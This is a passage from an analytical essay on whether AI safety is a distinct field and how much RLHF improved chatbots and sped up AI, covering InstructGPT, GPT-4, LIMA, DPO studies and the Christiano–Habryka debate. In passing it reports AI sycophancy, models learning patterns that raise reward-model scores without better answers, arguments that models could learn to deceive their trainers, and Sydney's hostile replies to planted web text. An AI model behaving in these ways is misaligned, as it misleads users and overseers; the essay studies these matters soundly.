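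Other studies draw the boundary differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers partly from a list of 35 laboratories and individual authors, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Russell's centre. *What Holds AI Safety Together?* mapped co-authorship in a hand-picked canon and acknowledges that every such sample is "opinionated". Citations were considered for the map, but there seemed to be no sensible way to add them. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems* alone. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, did group papers by citation. Its three areas were reward learning, robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). CSET left open whether AI safety is a single field, calling it "a research field (or set of research fields)".

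The best evidence that AI safety is a separate community shows how separate it is from AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and unfairness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and examined who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations were within one field. Random pairing would give about half, since the network had 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors.

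Roytburg and Miller found a divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They didn't compare safety researchers with the rest of machine learning, and many of the papers they studied came from ordinary machine learning conferences. They also caution that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, and that ideas can spread between groups that don't write papers together. They write that effective altruism heavily influenced AI safety, but they base this on background reading, and their network analysis doesn't test it.

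The present field of AI safety is also hard to use as an explanation for RLHF, because most of its growth came later. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, still described it as "a relatively new field" with most technical questions open. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at major conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest rise, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, came after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous. Most of the safety papers appeared at four mainstream machine learning conferences. RLHF may have influenced today's field of AI safety more than the field influenced the development of RLHF.

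### Two arguments about the field

The argument that RLHF proves AI safety is a field in its own right goes roughly like this:

1. The people who developed RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to make advanced AI safe.
2. Research that people do to make AI safe belongs to AI safety.
3. The result was new and important.
4. A field that produces new and important results is a field in its own right.
5. So AI safety is a field in its own right.

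The authors' writing from before 2017 supports the first premise well. The third is true if the result is that deep networks can learn from human feedback with little human effort. The second is weaker, because reinforcement learning done for safety reasons is still reinforcement learning, just as a chemist who works on batteries because of climate change is still doing chemistry. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano himself says that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and that people should reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. The fourth premise is false because branches of a field also produce discoveries. Computer vision has produced many and is still part of AI.

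The opposite argument starts from the borrowed parts:

1. RLHF's basic loop, its formula for choices and its learning algorithms came from outside AI safety.
2. RLHF is AI safety's most successful method.
3. If a field borrowed even its most successful method, it has no methods of its own.
4. A field with no methods of its own never stood apart from the fields it borrowed from.
5. So AI safety never stood apart from machine learning.

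The first premise is mostly right, and the second is right if success means being used. But the third doesn't follow, because RLHF isn't typical of AI safety research. Companies adopted it because it fitted easily into their existing work, so it was bound to resemble ordinary machine learning. Debate and iterated amplification are more distinctive, and far fewer people use them.

Most fields would not count as separate under the fourth premise, because they borrow from other fields. Epidemiology borrows its methods from statistics. Machine learning borrowed the Bradley-Terry model from statistics and the idea of reward from psychology, but few people conclude that it was never separate from either.

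### Three kinds of independence

A group of researchers can depend on others for funding but not for ideas, or the reverse. Both arguments also overlook this, because they assume that a field is either independent or not.

A field is intellectually independent if it has questions or methods that another field would not have supplied. RLHF's methods do not meet this standard, but there is a much better case for the question that led Christiano to RLHF, which was how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves. For years, few people outside the safety community worked on that question. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning assumed that people could judge the behaviour they saw.

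Work is financially independent of a funder if it could have gone ahead without that funder's money. RLHF depended on AI companies, and more so as it moved to language models, where the computing and the labellers cost far more than $61. It seems not to have depended on effective altruist money in 2017, because Google was paying three of the authors and OpenAI had other donors. Russell's Berkeley centre, by contrast, depended on Open Philanthropy for its launch, although its central idea came from an ordinary academic career. On money alone, "a product of effective altruism" describes the centre much better than it describes RLHF.

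Social independence depends on whom people live, work and publish with. The OpenAI half of the team had very close social ties to effective altruism, since two of its three members shared a house with the head of the movement's best-known grantmaker. There is less evidence of such ties for the DeepMind half. Both halves also belonged to mainstream machine learning and presented the 2017 paper at the field's main conference.

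People tend to confuse these kinds of evidence. Christiano's housemates didn't supply the algorithm, which followed papers by Akrour's group, and that group had no visible connection to effective altruism. But the shared house is memorable, and it makes "effective altruists developed RLHF" sound like a claim about where the ideas came from.

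## Experiments on how much RLHF improves language models

The acceleration argument holds only if RLHF itself made chatbots useful. The main cause could instead have been a better underlying model, supervised fine-tuning or a free web page. Researchers can separate some of these causes by training copies of the same model with and without RLHF.

"Useful" can also mean several things:

- **New abilities.** The model solves problems it couldn't solve before, however people asked.
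- **Easier access to existing abilities.** The model does on a plain request what it used to do only with a careful prompt or after many tries.
- **Fewer embarrassing outputs.** The model makes fewer things up, insults fewer people and refuses more dangerous requests.

A company can make money from any of these, but only the first makes the model fundamentally more capable.

### InstructGPT

The most detailed early comparison is OpenAI's own. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages:

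1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking K answers gives K × (K − 1) / 2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36.
3. The supervised model practised on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's score as its reward, minus the drift penalty from Ziegler's 2019 project.

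OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a test to select people who could spot sensitive content and who ranked answers much as the researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

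In the most famous result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. But InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two. A more useful comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time.

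That's a large gap, but InstructGPT had learned from more human work, since it had the contractors' rankings as well as their written answers. The experiment doesn't show how well supervised fine-tuning would have done if the contractors had spent all their time writing answers. The written answers were also short. For prompts that contractors had made up, half the answers were 18 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one). In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues thought the supervised model might be producing very short or broken text. Training on longer written answers might have closed some of the gap.

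A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had. This makes it less likely that InstructGPT had merely learned its trainers' preferences.

RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by having the model keep practising on ordinary text during RLHF:

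objective = reward model's score − drift penalty + γ × log(probability the model gives to ordinary text)

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the ordinary text in training. With this extra term, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing the drift penalty instead worked less well, because it greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

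People could prefer a model with lower test scores because the tests covered little of what they wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of OpenAI customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

InstructGPT's clearest gains over GPT-3 were in following instructions and avoiding some bad outputs. On tasks where the model should have used only the text it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, it was no better than GPT-3. When asked for toxic text, it followed that instruction better too, and its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

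There was less evidence that RLHF gave models new abilities. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its training data was over 96% English and contained little code. But GPT-3 could also do these things with more careful prompting, and Ouyang and colleagues showed selected examples instead of measuring the difference.

The small amount of computing that RLHF required supports the acceleration argument. The RLHF stage for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, this kind of training was a better investment than a larger model.

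### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI's commercial models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 look like a natural experiment, because OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT.

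RLHF made only a small difference on standard tests. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reported that text-davinci-003 was about as good as text-davinci-002 on most language tasks and worse on two, classifying sentiment and matching sentences by meaning. It concluded that RLHF made the answers more human-like but did little to improve performance directly. Christiano also thought the improvement was real but modest.

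Some users disagreed. One tried text-davinci-002 in several small Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, and thought it did badly, but quickly found ChatGPT much better at conversation. These impressions don't contradict the test results, because a sentiment classification score is weak evidence of conversational ability.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 may understate or overstate the effect of human feedback. The training data for text-davinci-002 included model-written answers that human raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. Training on such answers is a crude way of optimising for human approval, so both models had learned from human feedback and the comparison may understate its effect. But OpenAI generally used the best data it had at the time, so the newer model may have had better data as well as RLHF, which would overstate the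 effect. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, OpenAI also said that text-davinci-003 could write longer texts, and readers may have liked the length.

### GPT-4's exam results

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from its initial training on text. OpenAI had little reason to play down a method it used in its main product, so this is good evidence that RLHF added almost nothing to what GPT-4 knew.

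The exam results are much weaker evidence about usefulness than about ability. Each exam prompt began with examples of similar questions, correct answers and explanations, which showed the model without RLHF what to do. Most people who type a question into a chatbot don't supply examples, so the test removed the difficulty that RLHF is supposed to solve.

RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 was only slightly better at it than GPT-3.5. But RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. Before the training, answers it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

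### Doing without RLHF

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tried to make a good assistant without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 prompts and answers. They expected this to work because they thought a model learns almost all its knowledge in initial training, and later training only teaches it which style and format to use.

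People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. LIMA's were as good or better:

- 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, which had RLHF
- 58% of the time against Google's Bard
- 46% of the time against Anthropic's Claude, which had learned from AI feedback
- 43% of the time against GPT-4, which had RLHF

"As good or better" includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. More importantly, LIMA and the assistants it was compared with were built on different base models. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a second version of LIMA with RLHF, so they showed that a decent assistant doesn't need RLHF, but not whether RLHF would have improved LIMA.

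LIMA's training data also reflected some human preferences. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where Zhou and colleagues chose top answers that had high scores from users' votes. Like text-davinci-002, LIMA imitated answers that people had already rated highly. This suggests that much of the value of human feedback may come from selecting good text, regardless of which algorithm is used to train on it.

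LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had only 13 examples about harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compares RLHF and supervised versions of the same model. On prompts testing harmlessness, people preferred the RLHF model's answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5%. On prompts testing helpfulness, they preferred the RLHF model's answers 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30%. If these results are typical, RLHF did more to prevent harmful answers than to make chatbots helpful.

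### Preference training now

These experiments are a few years old, and much of the reinforcement learning developers now use rewards results that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This method needs neither human raters nor a model of their judgement.

Many developers have replaced RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so its results show how much training on preferences improves a model, which is not necessarily how much RLHF in the strict sense would improve it.

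*Rufus-Air* (2026) shows where RLHF can fit in this newer kind of training. Its recipe has eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The model then goes through three stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions, and three more on using tools. RLHF, which was the main part of post-training in 2022, is the last stage and improves open-ended answers that no program can check.

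Preference training can still raise test scores considerably. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes applying DPO to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning:

| Test | Supervised only | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of answers, judged by an AI model) | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 |
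| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.4 |

More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which is itself a test of preference. Without it, the average gain was a little over 4 points. The gain on MATH is stronger evidence of improvement, and it contrasts with GPT-4's flat exam scores.

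This experiment replaced human preferences with a rule based on model size. Each pair contained an answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the training treated the larger model's answer as better. Both models were smaller than the model being trained. So part of the apparent benefit of human feedback may come from training on comparisons, whether or not people make them.

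A higher score on one attempt can mean a new ability or better use of an old one. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) separates these more clearly, using logic problems whose solutions a program can check. It compares two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one that also had DPO. Both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while only the DPO version solved another 25 and only the supervised version solved another 8. DPO made correct answers more consistent but added very little to the range of problems the model solved.

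Researchers are having a similar argument about checkable rewards. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) describes one line of work that asks whether such training expands a model's reasoning or mainly makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce. One way to tell is to give the model many tries. If it has a probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k tries is

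1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 2% chance on each of two problems. After training, it has a 60% chance on the first and no chance on the second. The average chance of solving a problem is then:

| Tries | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Training made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can now solve fewer problems. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a similar result from a real experiment on competition mathematics. A model trained on checkable rewards beat its earlier version when each had 16 tries per problem, but lost when each had 256. This was one model on one test, and longer training on harder problems might well add abilities. But it shows why a better score on a single try doesn't prove a new ability.

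It's still hard to measure how much any one stage contributes. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) had to compare five training sequences to separate the stages' effects. The methods also need different data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) points out that this makes clean comparisons difficult, because an apparent effect of the algorithm may come from the data.

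### New situations and repetitive answers

RLHF might also help a model handle requests unlike those in its training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes impressive results on new prompts, but notes that nobody had fully compared how RLHF and supervised fine-tuning change as models grow. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds some theoretical support by proving an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which is much simpler than the reward models companies use.

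Neither result shows that supervised fine-tuning would do worse. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning also worked well on new and much harder tasks when the training prompts were varied and the answers showed their reasoning. Data quality mattered more than changes to the algorithm. Some of RLHF's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with supervised models trained on poor examples.

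Repetitive answers are a well-known drawback of RLHF. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that training after the initial stage makes a model's answers less varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports the same result using a new measure on OLMo 2, a model whose developers published the versions from each stage. Variety fell at every stage, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning.

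RLHF seems to get too much of the blame for reducing the variety of models' outputs, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason at length lost 62% of its original variety during supervised fine-tuning, and one trained to follow ordinary instructions lost 38%. Later reinforcement learning restored a little of the reasoning model's variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured roughly how many next words a model treats as plausible. Training on preferences lowered this number slightly, from 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT.

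Less variety is a problem for someone who wants ten ideas for a novel, though not for someone who wants the capital of France. It can also limit how much RLHF improves a model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies falling variety as one of two main obstacles to gaining more from RLHF. The other is that models learn phrases and patterns that raise the reward model's score without improving the answer.

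### Does a higher preference score mean a safer model?

If people like a model's answers more after RLHF, a company may describe this as progress on alignment. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested whether scores like these measure anything different from general capability. They did it in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.
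2. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the pattern that explained most of the differences between models. It explained about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones about 0%, and opposite ones −100%.

Two of the tests measured human preference. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, had a 62.1% correlation with capability. MT-Bench, where an AI model grades answers to 80 conversational questions by standards meant to match people's preferences, had a 78.7% correlation. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two preference tests looked much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could raise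 its "alignment" scores without making its models safer.

Ren and colleagues' correlations don't measure the effect of RLHF, because they compared different models, many of them different sizes, rather than the same model with and without RLHF. People may prefer answers from smarter models. Capability doesn't fully explain preference, though, since people preferred the smallest version of InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times its size.

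More capable chat models did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to favour, with a correlation of −66.8%. The correlation was almost the same, −65.6%, among models without chat training, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation, though it may still make sycophancy worse.

### From better answers to a bigger market

The acceleration argument is about money and adoption, but raters' choices between two answers don't measure whether customers would pay. A model with a 73% win rate over the old one might attract almost no new users if the old model was already good enough for most tasks. A small drop in offensive answers might matter much more than any average score if it determines whether a company is willing to release a product at all.

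At launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT combined RLHF with a newer model, a convenient chat window and free access. Nobody released an otherwise identical chatbot without RLHF to see how many people would use it. Christiano's view is that simpler methods would have worked about as well. A critic disagreed, arguing that good dialogues for supervised training would have been harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over things like controversial remarks, which had caused earlier chatbots to fail.

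OpenAI's customers had already used versions of InstructGPT trained only on written demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues collected many of their prompts from those customers. Supervised models were therefore useful enough for some people to try in 2021 or early 2022. But those people had joined a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, and the general public might have been less patient.

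The closest thing to a market test was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. The same critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. But that argument relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had used supervised training instead. Even if the guess was right, Microsoft may just have trained it on bad examples.

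## Estimates of how far RLHF sped up AI

Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI are informed guesses, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without it. The most detailed guesses are in Christiano's January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the comments under it. Christiano wrote the essay to defend the work, though some readers treat it as a confession that RLHF did more harm than good.

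### What Christiano argued

Christiano wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. His main reason was that researchers can't get far with hard alignment problems until they have built solutions to the easy ones. Someone who warns that RLHF will fail subtly won't persuade many people if nobody has built it, especially while existing models misbehave in much cruder ways. He also thought safety researchers were taking some weak arguments too seriously and could learn more by testing their warnings on a working system.

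Christiano thought a lot of earlier alignment research mattered only if training on human judgement needed an impossible amount of feedback. Once experiments had shown that it didn't, researchers could stop that work and concentrate on the ways RLHF actually fails. He also valued the practical experience. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought some of them were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

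He then answered four arguments that RLHF had done net harm:

- **It makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer.** This is the acceleration argument, and he spent the most time on it.
- **It hides problems that people would otherwise fix properly.** He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study them, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder tricks.
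- **It produces more dangerous models than imitation does.** He thought this was probably false for equally useful models, but he wasn't sure. When a commenter worried that RLHF distorts a model's picture of the world, he answered that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all the same changes.
- **Training on human judgement can't work, so a first step in that direction is worthless.** He agreed that this would be a powerful objection if it were true. But he thought the arguments that models will learn to deceive their trainers showed only that it could happen, and couldn't justify 90% confidence instead of 50%.

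He countered the acceleration argument by writing that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation worked nearly as well. He expected it to become more important, but thought companies would be developing it anyway by then. He also disliked the idea of slowing AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a more useful AI system might bring a dangerous one closer, a risk that tax reform doesn't carry.

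His last reply was that if people underestimate AI for longer, they will catch up in a rush when they notice. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, since a company spending $1 billion can still scale up very quickly. He expected this rush to cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

People have understandably read this as a confession. Christiano set out the objections under the heading "The case for a negative impact", and a reader who skips the sentence after it could mistake them for his own opinions. He also wrote that work on RLHF isn't automatically good for alignment, but this only qualified his claim. He was still excited about improving RLHF with better feedback and tougher testing.

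In the comments, he said the objection he found most compelling was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected methods like debate to show interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. This objection weakens his case more than the four arguments he listed, because he started early mainly to get to the follow-up research.

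He also thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train large language models, rather than that they had worked on RLHF.

### "A few days"

Christiano added a footnote long after publishing the essay, because people were interpreting it in very different ways. He "would wildly guess" that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

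These figures are consistent with each other. If "a few tenths" means 0.3%, then over four years

0.003 × 4 × 365 ≈ 4.4 days

The estimate is easy to misquote, though. It covers one person, so it leaves out Irving, Stiennon and everyone else who worked on RLHF. It also includes his early work on training language models, some of which would have mattered without RLHF. Safety researchers could still have had a large effect as a group. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by four days and their effects added up, the total would be more than a year.

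Christiano thought that even bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would do no major harm and might help, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that losing a week of their work didn't matter much.

### The $10 billion argument

The main challenge came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared. He was baffled that Christiano could call RLHF unimportant to profits less than two months after ChatGPT came out. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, with an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

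He was wrong about that because, as Christiano pointed out, ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and was much easier to use. Christiano added that few people had realised how good language models had become. He expected people to find out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it was reasonable to call OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT destructive, but not to count it as $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have invested.

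He also objected that Habryka's way of assigning causes would add up to far more than 100%. If ChatGPT gets $10 billion, how much is left for the invention of transformers, Google's decisions or Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI? Habryka answered with rough numbers:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about 50% between years, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
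3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, which makes $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that, which seemed reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and now said he would probably accept the figure. As a share of the total, it was fairly small:

$10 billion / $500 billion = 2%

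$10 billion / $200 billion = 5%

He even corrected the mathematics in Habryka's favour. When many independent causes push investment up or down, their variances (the average squared distance from the mean) add up to the total variance, but their sizes can add up to more than the total variation because some cancel out. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, then 100 independent causes of $10 billion each would account for all of it, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT, transformers and dozens of other causes could therefore each have had an effect of that size.

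Another commenter thought the total was much too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have about 55,000 people working on AI. Their entire workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000 people. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. A smaller total would help Habryka's argument. With his own estimate of $100 billion for start-ups, the total would be $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it.

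### From dollars to weeks

The next step was to turn money into time. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring forward AGI, AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he thought the effect would be less than a week. He didn't show his working, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. If progress speeds up in proportion to spending, then one year of higher spending saves

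52 weeks × 0.02 ≈ 1 week

52 weeks × 0.05 ≈ 2.6 weeks

His figure for one year is lower, presumably because each extra dollar buys less progress than the last.

Christiano estimated that OpenAI would have slowed AGI by one to four weeks overall by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI instead of ordinary applications, so he multiplied Christiano's estimate of its effect, one to two weeks, by three to five, which gives 3 to 10 weeks. He got the rest from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and from the tendency of investment to attract more investment.

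The multiplier therefore explains most of the gap, and there was little evidence for it. Habryka said he was very uncertain about it and had "randomly guessed" at a similar number in the past. In February, when he read that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. Since one news story could change his estimate that much, "8 to 16 weeks" is probably a rough guess of a few months.

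Still, their views had moved much closer together. Both thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by weeks, not years, and Habryka remarked that their numbers weren't enormously far apart.

But those are estimates for ChatGPT. The acceleration argument needs an estimate for RLHF, and there they were much further apart. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano didn't give a percentage, but he thought a ChatGPT trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The table assumes, for illustration, that this leaves RLHF with 10%:

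| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment from ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | $10 billion |
| Speed-up from that money | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 to 5 times as much |
| Whole speed-up from ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share | 10% (assumed) | At least 50% |
| Speed-up from RLHF | 1 to 3 days | At least 4 to 8 weeks |

Their estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of four to eight, and on this assumption their estimates for RLHF differ by a factor of at least 20. So although they argued at length about investment, they disagreed more about how good ChatGPT would have been without RLHF.

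The table also leaves out whether someone else would have added RLHF soon afterwards. Christiano considered this "a huge correction" and wanted to ask how many dollars had arrived earlier, and how much earlier. Money that arrives in 2023 instead of 2024 speeds up a race much less than money that would otherwise never have arrived. Habryka doubted that anyone else was about to add RLHF, so he saw less need for the correction.

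He also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google further into the race. He considered them less careful than the leading AI laboratories and more likely to make regulation difficult. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't.

### The argument over Sydney

A few weeks later, Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's hostile chatbot, which may have been trained without RLHF, as evidence about how much RLHF had contributed. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

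One commenter partly supported him, arguing that standard tests measure average performance on tame questions and are a poor guide to what will happen when users of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling, try to abuse a company's product. The small difference in test scores between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could therefore accompany a large difference in commercial value. But the same commenter noted that Sydney could search the web and that people were deliberately planting text for it to find, which made the comparison with ChatGPT less reliable.

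Another commenter blamed poor training. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. This is decent evidence that supervised training can produce a better chatbot than Sydney, but it concerns only the repetition, and Sydney made the news for its hostility. Habryka accepted that bad data might be the cause, but he offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied on more supervised training.

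The most useful suggestion was that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how bad a model's worst answers are. This agrees with the experiments in which RLHF improved harmlessness more than helpfulness. It also makes Habryka's estimate of "at least half" easier to believe. One user objected that he generated five answers at a time and kept the best, so the worst didn't matter to him. That works for an enthusiast at home, but a company like Microsoft can't reasonably expect the public to do the same.

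### Nielsen's criticism

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, called practical alignment work in general "extremely accelerationist" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily provoked into saying terrible things, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of The New York Times. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, arguing that nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without those systems there would be no nuclear threat.

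Nielsen admired Christiano's essay for its integrity but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous AI, a criticism that makes no sense if the essay is a confession.

Nielsen's comparison with Tay exaggerates the effect of RLHF. In 2022 OpenAI could have released a model trained with supervised fine-tuning instead, which would have been much better than Tay. Christiano also thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their far weaker underlying models. Nielsen's argument works better for alignment techniques as a group, because a raw language model would have been very hard to sell to the public. But Christiano was asking how much RLHF improved on the next best technique. Alignment techniques together may have made the chatbot boom possible, with RLHF alone making only a small difference.

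Nielsen said he was torn by an "alignment dilemma": humanity may have no chance of building safe systems without practical work on them, but the same work speeds up an outcome that he expected to be bad. He didn't conclude that people should stop this work.

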